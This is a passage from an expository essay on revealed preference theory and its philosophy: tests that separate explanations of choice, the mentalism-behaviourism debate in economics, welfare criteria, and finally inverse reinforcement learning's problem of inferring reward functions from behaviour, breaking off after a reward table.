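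These theorems don't show that Bob chooses by maximizing a preference. If he overlooks the same options every time, his choices from pairs may still fit one perfectly, and Alice will then converge on a preference that isn't his. If she offered pairs to the man in the unfamiliar restaurant, she would learn that he ranks salmon above steak, but not that he prefers steak when he trusts the kitchen, however many pairs she offered.

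### Testing the explanations of the dinner

One can tell the explanations apart by changing something that matters under one of them but not under the others. The table shows what the man would order after each change under each explanation. The column for attention assumes that he prefers salmon and overlooks it on the full menu. The last column is for a man who always orders the second most expensive dish.

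| Menu | Change | Information | Attention | Justification | Second most expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| salmon, steak | The waiter convinces him that the kitchen is good | steak | salmon | salmon | salmon |
| all three | He learns that the frogs' legs come from the restaurant next door | salmon | steak | steak | steak |
| all three | The waiter points out the salmon | steak | salmon | steak | steak |
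| all three | The waiter gives him an excuse to order salmon | steak | salmon | salmon | steak |
| all three | Frogs' legs cost $2 instead of $4.50 | steak | steak | steak | salmon |

No two columns are the same, so the full set of tests would separate all four explanations. If the man instead prefers steak but overlooks it on the two-dish menu, the waiter should point it out.

It is difficult to design a test that changes only one thing. A waiter who says "The salmon is excellent tonight" draws the diner's attention to the salmon, gives him an excuse to order it and tells him something about the kitchen. If the restaurant instead openly picked the salmon as its dish of the day by lot, the diner would have an excuse to order it but no new information about the food. The announcement would still mention the salmon, though, so a diner who had overlooked it would also switch. The experimenter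 therefore also needs the test in which the waiter merely points out the salmon.

The same man can't take every test, because he can't forget what the waiter has told him. An experimenter would therefore randomly assign many diners to the conditions and compare their orders. Suppose 30% of diners order steak from the menu of two when the waiter says nothing, and 50% do when he convinces them that the kitchen is good. The news would then have changed the orders of at least a fifth of the diners who heard it, though other diners may have had other reasons for their choices.

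If the orders don't change, the result is harder to interpret. Information may never have been the cause, or the diners may not have believed a waiter who praised his own kitchen. Asking them afterwards how good they thought the kitchen was would help to tell which explanation is right.

A theory may also pass a test that leaves questions about its hidden entities unanswered. In the experiment with the two films, the subjects' behaviour depended on whether they had an excuse, but this didn't show whether they wanted company.

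### Can a standard model do the same job?

Economists who model imperfect reasoning often hear that a standard model, with fully rational agents, could produce the same behaviour. Spiegler (2011) argues in *But Can't We Get the Same Thing with a Standard Model?* that this objection is too easy to make. A standard model that mimics the behaviour tends to bring "extra baggage", further assumptions that nobody has good reason to accept.

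His test case is his own model of a market for quacks, which Rubinstein (2021) summarizes in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*. Several healers compete on price, although their treatments work no better than doing nothing. Each patient relies on one anecdote about each healer and one about somebody who went untreated, and expects each option to turn out for her as it did in the anecdote.

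Suppose there are two healers, half of all patients recover whether or not they are treated, and recovery is worth €100. A patient hears one anecdote about each healer and one about an untreated person. She considers paying only if the untreated person stayed ill, and then she goes to the cheapest healer with a success story. A healer who charges almost €100 makes a sale if his own anecdote is good and the other two are bad. This has a probability of 1/8, so he earns about €12.50 per patient on average. If he undercuts his rival, the rival's anecdote no longer has to be bad, and the probability of a sale rises to 1/4. He then earns more than €12.50 per patient only if his price is above €50, so competition never pushes the price of this worthless treatment below €50.

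A standard model could produce exactly the same sales and prices by replacing anecdotes with tastes. Each patient would value each healer, and also staying at home, at either €100 or nothing, with equal chances. But in this model patients get something they value at more than its price, so a ban on these healers would hurt the people it was meant to protect. Publishing the recovery rates in a newspaper could tell the two models apart, because patients who had relied on anecdotes would have a reason to stop paying, while patients who know their own tastes would ignore the article.

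Another standard model assumes that the patients have unusual beliefs. If a patient is certain that each healer cures either everybody or nobody, and that either everybody or nobody recovers without treatment, she reasons faultlessly when she treats one anecdote about each option as conclusive. But these beliefs rule out the same healer curing one patient and failing with another, so any patient who has heard of such a case is a problem for this model.

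Spiegler concludes that economists should impose a greater burden of proof on rationalizations offered to refute models of bounded rationality.

There is still a case for trying the standard model first, because people can reason badly in countless ways, and a theorist who is free to choose the mistake can explain almost anything. Rubinstein reports the common complaint that models of bounded rationality are more specific, less general and more arbitrary than standard ones. He replies that every model makes very special assumptions, but he also says a model of bounded rationality should specify a reasoning procedure that makes sense and has some connection with what we observe in real life. He considers a model bad if its agents merely violate some requirement of rationality, without such a procedure. The limited-attention explanation of the dinner does poorly by this standard, because it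 leaves unexplained why frogs' legs on the menu would make a man overlook salmon.

The additional assumptions of a standard model may also be true. Emir Kamenica showed in 2008 that some apparently irrational effects of a shop's product range could come from customers sensibly learning from what the shop stocks. Similarly, the standard explanation of the man in the restaurant assumes that he takes frogs' legs as a sign of a good kitchen, which is plausible enough that Luce and Raiffa built their story on it. For standard models and their rivals alike, the test is whether the assumptions that make a model fit have other consequences that turn out to be right.

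### Predicting choices in new situations

Two rationalizations may fit every recorded choice but predict different choices next. Dietrich and List complain that standard choice theory predicts little about new situations, because a ranking of familiar options leaves out unfamiliar ones, whereas a preference over bundles of properties may cover them.

One of their examples is a voter who chooses experienced candidates in one election and young candidates in another. Experienced means more than 20 years in politics, and young means under 50. Every candidate happens to be exactly one of the two, so in the first election he may have been voting for experience or against youth. Both explanations fit his votes, but they make different predictions about a 45-year-old who entered politics at 22. In an election like the first, he would vote for her if he likes experience, but not if he dislikes youth.

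Dietrich and List also prove that if a rationalization lets the agent's motives change with the situation, another one with fixed motives produces the same choices. Chocoholic Coco, for example, ignores the size of fruit until he smells chocolate. His choices also fit fixed motives that concern both size and the presence of chocolate, and that leave him indifferent to size when there is no chocolate. Suppose the baskets without chocolate have so far contained only small and medium fruit. If chocolate is what makes Coco care about size, he will still pick at random when such a basket also contains a big fruit. A model with fixed motives that includes only the comparisons his choices have revealed makes no prediction for that basket, because he has never compared a big fruit with anything when there was no chocolate.

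How far one can extend a rationalization depends on how much one assumes. The most cautious predictions concern situations that offer the same bundles of listed properties as some earlier situation. Dietrich and List prove that these predictions are accurate if the agent's choices in the wider range of situations still fit some model of the kind they propose. "Courageous" predictions ignore differences in properties that the agent doesn't seem to care about. They are accurate if the model of the agent's past choices still holds and no new feature of the situation changes what motivates her. Someone who has only watched her choose among ordinary goods can't know whether the presence of luxury goods would change her motives.

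Dietrich and List argue that an explanation without a psychological basis fits the observed choices by coincidence, so it is more likely to fail in a new situation. They conclude that even economists who care only about prediction should want psychologically adequate explanations.

The theorems prove only that a model predicts well if it continues to hold. They don't prove that psychologically accurate models are the ones that continue to hold, and sometimes an inaccurate model does just as well. The guest who books hotels by checklist never adds up points, but a points system predicts her choices among new hotels perfectly. The two models' predictions differ when her circumstances change. If she is in a hurry and has time to check only for a sea view, the checklist implies that she will accept any hotel that has one, while the points system implies that she will still care about breakfast.

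### Watching people choose

Dietrich and List suggest that verbal reports or brain measurements could help decide between rationalizations, though some economists object in principle to using such evidence. Dietrich and List suspect that people know more about which properties they care about than about what made them care. Asking Coco whether he wanted a big fruit might therefore be more useful than asking whether the smell of chocolate affected him.

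People may also have reasons to give false answers. Rubinstein describes a director who wants to admit only applicants with transitive preferences. He asks them to compare three options, two at a time, and tells them that their answers must be transitive. Everyone gets in, because applicants whose preferences form a cycle change one answer. Experiments by Glazer and Rubinstein (2012) suggest that many people cheat by starting from the truth and reversing the answer that breaks a rule. The director can identify the applicants with cycles only because he knows they cheat this way. He adds two odd rules, which some honest rankings also break. Applicants with a ranking can still comply by changing one answer, but applicants with a cycle break one of the new rules when they change an answer.

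A record of how people search can separate theories that predict similar final choices. In *Search and Satisficing* (2011), Caplin, Dean and Martin gave subjects lists of 10, 20 or 40 options. Each option was a sum of money written as a string of additions and subtractions, such as "four plus eight minus three", so working out its value took effort. Subjects often missed the best option. They might have looked at every option and made arithmetic errors, or stopped looking before they reached the best one.

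Final choices alone would not show how subjects reached them, so the experimenters let subjects change their selection as often as they liked within two minutes. The computer then chose a moment at random and paid whatever the subject had selected at that moment, so subjects had reason to always select the best option they had found so far. They mostly switched to better options, as one would expect of people who work through a list and recognize improvements. If they were bad at judging values, they should often have switched to worse ones. Most subjects also stopped once they had found an option above a certain value, as in Simon's account of satisficing.

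Eye-tracking could provide similar evidence about the man in the restaurant. It would support limited attention if he never looked at the word "salmon" on the full menu, and count against it if he read every line. Neither result would be conclusive, since he might look at a dish without considering it, or remember the salmon from the waiter's first visit. His eye movements also wouldn't distinguish the information explanation from the justification one, because he knows about all three dishes in both.

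### Ranking options without choosing a theory

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Bernheim and Rangel propose a criterion meant to work without telling the theories apart. An adviser can rank one option above another if a person never chooses the second when both are available, even if the adviser can't tell why the person chooses that way.

For the first diner, this ranks both salmon and steak above frogs' legs, which he never orders, but leaves salmon and steak unranked because he takes salmon from one menu and steak from another. For the second diner, it ranks salmon above steak and steak above frogs' legs but leaves salmon and frogs' legs unranked, so the ranking isn't transitive.

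If the observer has seen choices from every menu, however, the ranking cannot contain a cycle. Suppose it put x above y, y above z, and z above x. The person must choose something from {x, y, z}, but each option is ranked below another on the menu, so by the criterion she never chooses it there. Every menu therefore has at least one option with nothing ranked above it, and an adviser can always recommend that option.

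Because of this caution, the ranking may not compare the options on which advice would be most useful. The man in the restaurant already knows to avoid frogs' legs, but he might want advice on whether to order the steak. The explanation by information, unlike the ranking, implies that he should order it if the kitchen is good. More data can also make the ranking less complete, since one conflicting choice is enough to remove a comparison.

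Bernheim and Rangel allow the observer to discard choices that other evidence shows to be mistakes. In their example, American visitors to Britain look left and step in front of traffic coming from the right. Their stepping out is not evidence that they are willing to be hit by a car. But to decide which choices to discard, the observer needs some account of how people perceive their options, and this brings back much of the theory that the criterion was meant to avoid.

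The criterion can't detect a mistake that someone makes consistently, because the person's choices don't conflict. In Rubinstein and Salant's example, a man always chooses what makes him least happy, so the criterion ranks all his options in exactly the reverse order. In an example from Masatlioglu and colleagues, a shopper sees only the first aisle, and the criterion misranks the cereals.

Even the conclusion about frogs' legs depends on how the first diner chooses. One of the rankings that fit his choices under limited attention puts frogs' legs above salmon. That ranking is far-fetched because he says he detests frogs' legs, but the criterion uses only what he orders.

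## Are preferences and other posited entities real, or summaries of behaviour?

In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed basing consumer theory on choices. He wanted to rid economics of "the last vestiges of utility analysis", including the ranking to which other economists had reduced utility. He replaced that ranking with a condition that people's purchases must satisfy.

Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that this restriction did not yield everything that the theory of rankings implied about demand. It left out a symmetry between goods. If consumers are compensated for higher prices, an extra cent on a loaf of bread changes the demand for milk by as much as an extra cent on a pint of milk changes the demand for bread. Samuelson at first doubted that this mattered. But after Houthakker filled the gap with a stronger axiom in 1950, Samuelson said he had always wanted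 a theory with all the empirical implications of the old one.

The two theories now had the same implications for demand, so economists could conclude either that they did not need rankings, because choices already contained everything of interest, or that choices were very good evidence of rankings. Beck notes that a research programme intended to eliminate utility led to methods for calculating utility functions from choices.

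Two diners, Leo and Oscar, order the same dish from every menu. Leo likes salmon best, then steak, then frogs' legs, and always takes the dish he likes best. Oscar likes them in the reverse order but, like the man in Rubinstein and Salant's example, has a fault that makes him always take the dish he likes least. If a stranger orders as they do, is there a fact about whether she has Leo's preferences or Oscar's?

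### Three claims

"Revealed preference" is the name of a set of axioms and methods, but also of a philosophical doctrine. People who discuss the doctrine often run together three claims:

- *The evidence claim:* only choices count as evidence for or against an economic theory.
- *The content claim:* an economic theory asserts nothing beyond what people would choose, so two theories that imply the same choices are really one theory.
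- *The existence claim:* preferences are nothing beyond patterns of choice.

The evidence claim does not imply the other two. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, point out that an economist can rely entirely on choices and still believe they are evidence of something else. The phrase "revealed preference" suggests that behaviour reveals something other than behaviour.

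The content claim also doesn't imply the evidence claim. Clarke (2016), in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, imagines researchers who offer 20 people bundles of Coke and Pepsi over a year. They find that a single number sums up each person's choices, with higher numbers for people who lean towards Coke. They also find that the skin's electrical response when someone drinks a Coke predicts this number very well. They can now measure the skin responses of a thousand people and improve their estimate of the nation's choices without another year of experiments. The skin responses are therefore evidence relevant to the model, even though the model is only about choices.

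Clarke accepts the content claim for preferences in economic models but rejects the existence claim. An economist can use "preference" as shorthand for a pattern of choices without believing that people's everyday preferences are patterns of choice, just as a mapmaker can use a blue line to stand for a motorway without believing that motorways are blue lines.

According to the existence claim, there is no fact about whether the stranger is like Leo or Oscar, because there is only the pattern they share. According to the content claim, there may be such a fact, but it is not part of economics. Someone who accepts only the evidence claim can say that the fact matters to economics but that economists cannot discover it.

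### The case for mindless economics

The best-known recent defence of the doctrine is Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They were responding to researchers who wanted to test economic models with evidence from psychology and neuroscience, and to judge policies by what makes people happy rather than what they choose.

The case for treating preferences as summaries of behaviour is strongest as an argument about the division of labour between economics and neuroscience. Suppose an economist fits a utility function to past insurance purchases to predict how many people will drop their coverage if premiums rise. A neuroscientist then discovers that nothing in the brain calculates expected utility. The economist never claimed that anything did, and her predictions are as accurate as before. Even a critical Econlib post (2006) grants that results in one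 field cannot contradict results in another if the two are about different things.

Gul and Pesendorfer also argue that no physiological examination can identify someone's coefficient of risk aversion, a number that describes how much she will give up to avoid risk (quoted in Noahpinion 2015). Clarke's skin test doesn't fully answer this point, because the researchers had to compare skin responses with choices before they knew what the responses meant. Gul and Pesendorfer object to treating psychological findings as tests of economic models, but not to getting ideas for those models from psychology.

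Behaviourists claim that the difference between Leo and Oscar has no place in economics, because a restaurant would sell the same dishes to either of them. They can still accept that Oscar has a miserable dinner, and Dietrich and List don't suggest that behaviourists doubt, outside their work, that people have minds.

This position is harder to maintain once economists judge outcomes. Gul and Pesendorfer want to keep one modest standard, which counts a change as an improvement if it moves somebody to an outcome they prefer and nobody to one they like less. They measure preference by choices. Rubinstein and Salant show that even this standard needs more than choices. Suppose two friends have arranged to meet but forgot to say where. Both prefer meeting at the café to meeting at the station, and prefer either to missing each other. Each friend's choices can show that she goes wherever she expects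 the other to go. But neither chooses between meeting at the café and meeting at the station, because neither controls where the other goes. So the claim that the café is better for both rests on preferences that their choices in this situation can't reveal.

Letting one friend decide for both would be a different choice, and she might defer to what she thinks the other wants. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues more broadly that standard economics has content that no general choice procedure can reveal, and that economists therefore already make meaningful use of other evidence.

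### Evidence, content and existence

Dietrich and List defend *mentalism*, the view that preferences and beliefs are real mental phenomena, against *behaviourism*, the view that they are just redescriptions of behaviour. They want to persuade even economists who care only about predicting and explaining choices, and they begin with three replies to Gul and Pesendorfer.

Dietrich and List answer the claim that choices are economists' only evidence by pointing out that a science's evidence can grow. Microscopes made visible what earlier biologists could only guess at, and physicists detected the Higgs boson decades after they first posited it. Even if economists once had only choices to go on, that is no reason to ignore what people say or what brain scanners record now that they can use it. An economist may reply that relying on choices is what makes her work economics, a position Dietrich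 and List consider ad hoc but coherent. However, defining the discipline this way doesn't show that there are no mental states behind the choices.

One argument against the claim that theories of choice are only about behaviour uses the example of archaeology. Archaeologists have pots and pans for evidence, but their theories are about how people lived. Linguistics, too, moved away from behaviourism. Leonard Bloomfield, a leading behaviourist linguist, held that speakers have no "ideas" and that linguists need to study only the noise they make. Noam Chomsky and his followers later used what people say as evidence about unseen mental structures. For instance, they noticed that children hardly ever make certain mistakes that they would make if they learned by trial and error.

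Dietrich and List's third reply is that things can exist without being observable. Nobody sees an electron, only the trail of droplets it leaves in a cloud chamber. Under Occam's razor, we should not posit more than the evidence requires, but they add that we can also posit too little.

These replies show that preferences could be real. Dietrich and List argue that they are, appealing to what they regard as normal scientific practice. A theory's *ontological commitments* are whatever must exist in any world that fits the theory as its users intend it. Scientists usually take the commitments of their best theories at face value unless they have a separate reason to doubt those theories. The best economic theories of decisions all contain something that plays the role of preferences or beliefs, so economists should provisionally accept that people have such states. The theories may simplify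 these states, just as a physicist's model simplifies a volcano.

Clarke would reject the inference from using a theory to believing in what it posits. A physicist may use a frictionless model to calculate how a ball rolls down a slope. She accepts the model for this purpose but believes only that the friction is too small to matter. Economists can likewise accept a model of consumers with stable rankings without believing that consumers have them. A mentalist who replies that the rankings are simplified but real has to specify which of their features correspond to something in the consumer.

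Some features of a theory of choice clearly don't correspond to anything real. An agent who maximizes expected utility makes the same choices if the theorist doubles all her utilities or adds ten to each. Dietrich and List note that most economists think there is no fact about which set of numbers is right. But Dietrich and List think there can be facts about other differences that never affect choice. A guest who takes the medium apple might have a rule against taking the largest, or might want the other guests' esteem. These are different mental processes, and she would describe them differently if she were honest.

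The same reasoning implies that the stranger is like either Leo or Oscar. Dietrich and List say there is no such uncertainty when choices satisfy all the standard conditions, since exactly one ranking then fits. That is true only if the agent must take the option she ranks highest. Leo's and Oscar's orders satisfy all the conditions, yet opposite rankings fit them under different linking laws.

#### Minds and brains

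Dietrich and List agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economics shouldn't become a branch of neuroscience. Explaining behaviour by mental states is different from explaining it by brain processes, and the mentalism Dietrich and List defend requires only the first.

Suppose a cat walks into the kitchen while its owner is preparing food. It is much easier to explain this by saying that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen than by tracing the signals from its nose through its brain to its legs. If the owner then lets the cat smell food in the living room, the same explanation also predicts that it will go there instead, whereas the neural account would need an enormous amount of new detail.

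Even if a cat's mental states depend entirely on its brain, the brain may not be the best level at which to explain its behaviour. Similarly, someone whose computer crashes after they install a program looks for a software error before tracing electrons through the chips. Dietrich and List conclude that Gul and Pesendorfer make a good case for "brainless" economics, which does without neuroscience, but mistake it for a case for "mindless" economics, which does without mental states. Brain scans could still help to decide between two psychological explanations.

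### Preferences need beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Hausman raises a different objection, that we can't infer preferences from choices without assuming something about beliefs. Beck illustrates it with Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will make bad predictions about his next meal. If preferences were simply choices, knowing what Sam chose would be enough to know what he prefers.

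A behaviourist can try to include the belief in the circumstances of the choice. To prefer avocado to wasabi would then mean choosing avocado whenever one knows which is which. But Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, objects that this brings back the kind of psychological concept behaviourists wanted to remove. And they can't easily define beliefs in terms of behaviour, because inferring beliefs from bets requires assumptions about utility, as the example of Clara and Dora showed.

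Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts part of the objection. She thinks economists need a limited mentalism about beliefs to describe the options, but can still treat preferences as behavioural. On this view, Sam's option was "eating what he takes to be avocado cream". As Beck sets out her account, a description should be consistent with what the agent believes, and should include a perceived feature whenever the agent's belief about whether it is present would affect some choice. The description would mention the flavour Sam expects, but not the colour of the spoon if it makes no difference to his choices.

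Beck replies that expected flavour affects Sam's choices *because* Sam cares about flavour, so listing the features that matter is the same as listing what motivates him. This reply seems too strong, because an experimenter could vary the spoon's colour and the expected flavour and see which changes Sam's choice, without any view about why. But she would have to know what Sam believed each time. Hausman's argument is therefore a stronger objection to the evidence claim than to a behavioural definition of preference.

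### What is talk of preferences for?

Clarke, Thoma and Kate Vredenburgh have each defended a behavioural reading by giving preference talk a purpose that it could serve without describing minds.

Clarke thinks the purpose of economists' models of choice is to describe how external circumstances, such as prices, incomes and taxes, affect choices. He imagines a consumer, Adam, whose tastes shift with his mood and who sometimes buys kitchenware compulsively, although he would much rather rent films. An economist's model gives Adam a stable ranking and a stronger taste for kitchenware than he has. These errors partly cancel out, so the model describes his monthly purchases quite accurately. Clarke recommends accepting the model as an account of how a tax would affect Adam's shopping and rejecting it as an account of his psychology. The model would be less useful for predicting what Adam will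 buy after treatment for his compulsion, because it attributes his compulsive purchases to taste.

Thoma values behavioural preferences partly because they leave the agent's psychology in a black box. Economists can then keep a clear boundary with neighbouring fields, remain neutral about how people make decisions, and apply one theory to agents who make them in very different ways. Beck answers that *functionalism*, the view that what makes something a mental state is the role it plays, has the same advantages. A functionalist can attribute a preference to someone without knowing what inside that person plays the role.

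Thoma also argues that the preferences economists attribute to people are too detailed to be mental states. She describes someone who drinks coffee on an ordinary day because she likes the taste, but tea before an important meeting to calm her nerves. To give this person a consistent ranking, an economist has to define options such as "coffee on a day without an important meeting". Few people form an attitude to anything so specific before choosing a drink. Beck replies that a preference could be the whole mechanism that leads this person to choose coffee on some days and tea on others, including parts that become active only when she has a meeting, and that it need not be a conscious attitude.

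Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, argues that behavioural preferences can explain choices because an explanation can work by unifying many facts. The usual complaint is that if a preference is just a pattern of choice, then "she chose the falafel because she preferred it" means that she chose it because she chose it. But a ranking of ten dishes, for example, accounts for an agent's choices from all 1,013 menus that contain at least two of them, so it tells us more about any one choice than a restatement would.

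Vredenburgh (2024) argues in *Causal explanation and revealed preferences* that behavioural preferences can also give good causal explanations, for example when many different inner processes could produce the same preference, or when the environment is an important cause of the behaviour.

Beck doubts that patterns of choice can be causes in the sense economists need. Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea, and would rather toss a coin for coffee than toss one for tea. If her first preference is just her choice of coffee, and it causes her choice between the coin tosses, then changing the first choice alone should change the second. But if somebody pushed her hand towards the tea, she would still rather toss for coffee. To change both choices, one would have to change whatever produces them. This is a good objection to treating one choice as the cause of the other, but it does not count against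 explanation by unification, because a pattern can unify choices without causing any of them.

Beck also argues for mentalism on the grounds that a preference narrows down the mechanisms that could lie behind someone's choices. Suppose an economist observes the coffee drinker only on days without meetings. A utility function that always puts coffee above tea sums up those choices perfectly but misdescribes the mechanism, which would have led her to choose tea before a meeting. But Clarke can also deny that she prefers coffee in all circumstances, without mentioning a mechanism, because his shorthand covers what people would choose in circumstances that never arise.

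### Between behaviour and mind

Guala (2019) holds that preferences are *dispositions* that depend on beliefs, rather than behaviour or mental states. Fragility is also a disposition. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and things can be fragile for different physical reasons. Similarly, two people can have the same preference even if different processes produce it.

Beck discusses an example from Guala that shows how dispositions differ from observed choices. Neither Tony nor Vince gives money for a neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony would give if he thought others would, and regrets that the fair won't take place. Vince hates Christmas fairs and would give nothing whatever the others did. They make the same choice, but their preferences differ because they would respond differently to news that their neighbours were giving.

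We can also tell Leo from Oscar by how they respond to new information. Suppose both hate spoiled fish, and the waiter tells them the salmon has gone off. Leo switches to steak. Oscar, who always orders what he likes least, now has even more reason to order the salmon. Their dispositions therefore differ, even though they order the same dish from every menu on which nothing has spoiled.

One could restore the match by supposing that Oscar likes spoiled fish and everything else that Leo dislikes. Oscar would then react to all such news exactly as Leo does. On Guala's account, they would then seem to have the same preferences in the economist's sense, produced in different ways. A mentalist can still insist that only one of them enjoys his dinner.

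For Daniel Dennett, whether something has beliefs and desires depends on how well its behaviour can be predicted by treating it as a rational agent that has them, which he calls taking the *intentional stance*. In one of his examples, a woman answers the telephone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. A Martian who knew all the physics but had no concept of belief or desire might predict the same arrival after a vast calculation. He would still miss what it has in common with the other ways the two could have come, such as by taxi or by another road.

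Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are real in the way patterns in data are real. In a 1991 paper, he counted a pattern as real if it can be used to describe the data more briefly than listing them all, even if the description contains some errors. A diner's ranking of ten dishes would qualify, even if the diner occasionally departs from it. But two interpretations may describe the same person about equally well while getting different details wrong, and Dennett accepted that there may then be no deeper fact about which is correct.

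An interpreter of this kind would use everything Oscar does, not only his orders. If he grimaces at the salmon and gazes at other people's frogs' legs, the best interpretation is that he likes frogs' legs and keeps failing to order them. If he smiles, recommends the salmon to friends and in every other way behaves like Leo, Dennett would see no further fact that could make his tastes the reverse of Leo's. Dietrich and List borrow Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is often the right level of explanation, but they are more willing to believe that some further fact decides between two interpretations.

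Dietrich and List report Samir Okasha's view that the answer depends on what decision theory is used for. He thinks there are good reasons to treat its utilities and probabilities as mental states when the theory is used to explain what people do, but that it is appropriate to treat them as summaries of behaviour when it is used to work out how people ought to choose.

One reason for the second half of this view is that a mentalist adviser, who takes utilities to measure how strongly a person wants things, finds it hard to explain why that person must go by their average and not also give extra weight to avoiding the worst result. On the behavioural reading, the adviser asks only that the person's preferences between gambles satisfy axioms like Savage's, and the person doesn't have to consult any quantities in her head. She may reject one of the axioms, but the dispute is then about which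 preferences are reasonable.

An explanation of Oscar's order should therefore mention that he dislikes salmon. But an adviser who checks only whether his choices are consistent has no advice for him, because they are exactly as consistent as Leo's. Rubinstein and Salant say it would be absurd to treat such a man's choices as a guide to his well-being, so anyone who wants to help him needs to know more than whether his choices are consistent.

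### Are priorities and attention real?

Philosophers have written much less about whether priorities and attention are real. A theory of priorities seems to describe steps that a person goes through, so it may seem to imply a mental process more than a ranking does. But economists can also use the steps as a summary of the person's choices.

Rubinstein and Salant show how to recover such steps from choices in a version of the shortlist procedure. Someone choosing a hotel might first eliminate any that has fewer stars and a higher price than another, then apply a more complicated rule to the rest. Suppose she takes hotel B from some menu, but takes neither A nor B once hotel A is added. Then A must have eliminated B at the first step. Otherwise B would still have beaten its old rivals, and she would have taken either B or A. So she should never take B when A is available, which is a testable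 prediction.

Choices don't always show at which step a person eliminated an option. In the cycle data, the diner could have eliminated steak in favour of salmon at either step. Rubinstein and Salant's construction places that comparison in the second step, although she may eliminate steak in the first.

Under the content claim, these are two ways of writing down one theory. For a mentalist, there may be a fact about whether the diner chooses in two steps, since one could interrupt her halfway through and ask what she was still considering. But if she makes all the comparisons at once, or in a different order each evening, a mentalist should agree that the two steps are only a way of organizing her choices. The hotel guest with a checklist behaves differently in a hurry than she would with a points system. Guala could use that difference to tell the two models apart, even though they predict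 the same choice from every menu under ordinary conditions.

Attention raises the same question, since choices that satisfy WARP don't show whether a customer considered everything on offer or noticed only the product she took. Gul and Pesendorfer would have to treat these two accounts as equivalent. But if a shop assistant pointed to another shelf, only a customer who had overlooked something better would have a reason to switch. On a dispositional view, that difference is enough for there to be a fact about what she noticed.

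There may be no such fact about finer distinctions. Suppose the first diner reads the word "salmon" on the full menu, but it never enters into his decision. He may have overlooked the salmon, or considered it for an instant and forgotten it. In the theory of limited attention, an option belongs to the consideration set if the agent's ranking applies to it, so the salmon is outside the set on either description. A psychologist might want to distinguish the two, but an economist who takes consideration sets to be whatever plays this role in the theory doesn't need to.

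Dietrich and List's argument from the best theories gives less support to priorities and attention than to preferences. Nearly every economic theory of choice contains something that plays the role of a preference, but only some contain an order of criteria or a consideration set, and those theories have rivals that fit the same choices. Shortlists, for example, explained students' choices of payment plans barely better than a single ranking did. The case for priorities and attention therefore depends more on evidence that Gul and Pesendorfer would exclude, such as records of how people search. That evidence can be more direct than any evidence for preferences, because an observer can sometimes see which products a shopper picked up and in what order.

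## Can an agent's goals be inferred from its behaviour?

Computer scientists use a version of revealed preference for agents whose choices lead to further choices. In *reinforcement learning*, a programmer specifies a reward and a computer learns which actions earn the most reward. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an observer starts with the actions and looks for a reward that would explain them.

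Inferring an agent's goals from behaviour is rationalization with different data. The observer records the agent's *policy*, which is what she does in each *state*, or situation. The hidden entity is a *reward function*, which measures how good each state or action is for her. The linking law specifies how she plans, usually that she maximizes her total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

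An engineer who only wants a machine to copy an expert can use any reward that produces good copies. But *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) points out that finding out what a person is trying to achieve requires a reward that matches the person's real aims.

### A reward of zero

The problem goes back to *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which assumes that the agent plans perfectly. Suppose Mia is always either at home or in a café, and each hour she can stay or go to the other place. When she is at home she goes to the café, and when she is in the café she stays.

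A reward of 1 for each hour in the café and 0 for each hour at home explains this policy. If each hour's delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth, staying in the café forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, more than anything else Mia could do.

A reward of zero everywhere also explains why Mia goes to the café. Every policy then gives her a total reward of zero, so going to the café is as good as anything else she could do, including staying at home or walking back and forth all day. A reward of zero therefore rationalizes any policy, just as complete indifference weakly rationalizes any choices from menus.

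Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a condition for a policy to be optimal when rewards depend only on the state. A policy is optimal if and only if, in every state, the action it prescribes leads to states worth at least as much on average as those any other action leads to. Let *c* be the reward for an hour in the café and *h* the reward for an hour at home. Under Mia's policy the café is worth 10*c* and home is worth *h* + 9*c*, so the condition is 10*c* ≥ *h* + 9*c*, or *c* ≥ *h*. We can infer only that she likes the café at least as much as home.

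Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, this gives 1 to the café and 0 to home. The method rules out a reward of zero everywhere, but it also gives Mia the strongest liking for cafés that the scale allows, even though a slight one would have led to the same behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports another objection, that such methods assume the agent's policy beats every alternative by a fixed margin, while real behaviour is noisy and sometimes mistaken.

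### What noise reveals

Much of the later work assumes that the agent makes mistakes, but makes serious ones less often. In the *Boltzmann-rational* model, the probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power *βQ*, where *Q* is the value of taking that action and planning perfectly afterwards, and *β* measures how reliably the agent chooses the best action. If *β* is 1 and going to the café is worth 1 more to Mia than staying at home, she goes about 73% of the time. If her reward were zero everywhere, she would go only 50% of the time, so how often she stays at home gives an observer evidence against a zero reward.

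Even comparisons between outcomes made without mistakes can reveal too little about an agent's goals. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the example of a person who can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. She compares the possible results and always picks the one with the higher reward, so she prefers winning to the safe option, and the safe option to losing. Those answers fit a prize worth 5, which makes the gamble a bad one, and a prize worth 20, which makes it a good one. To find out whether the gamble is good or bad for her, the observer needs her to compare the gamble itself with the safe option.

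Mistakes don't remove all the ambiguity either. Noor behaves exactly like Mia, mistakes included, but has a different reward for each action:

| | Mia's reward | Noor's reward |
|---|---|---|
| At home, stays | 0 | 0 |
| At home, sets out for the café | 0 | 9 |
| In the café, stays | 1 | 0 |
| In the café, leaves | 1 | −9 |

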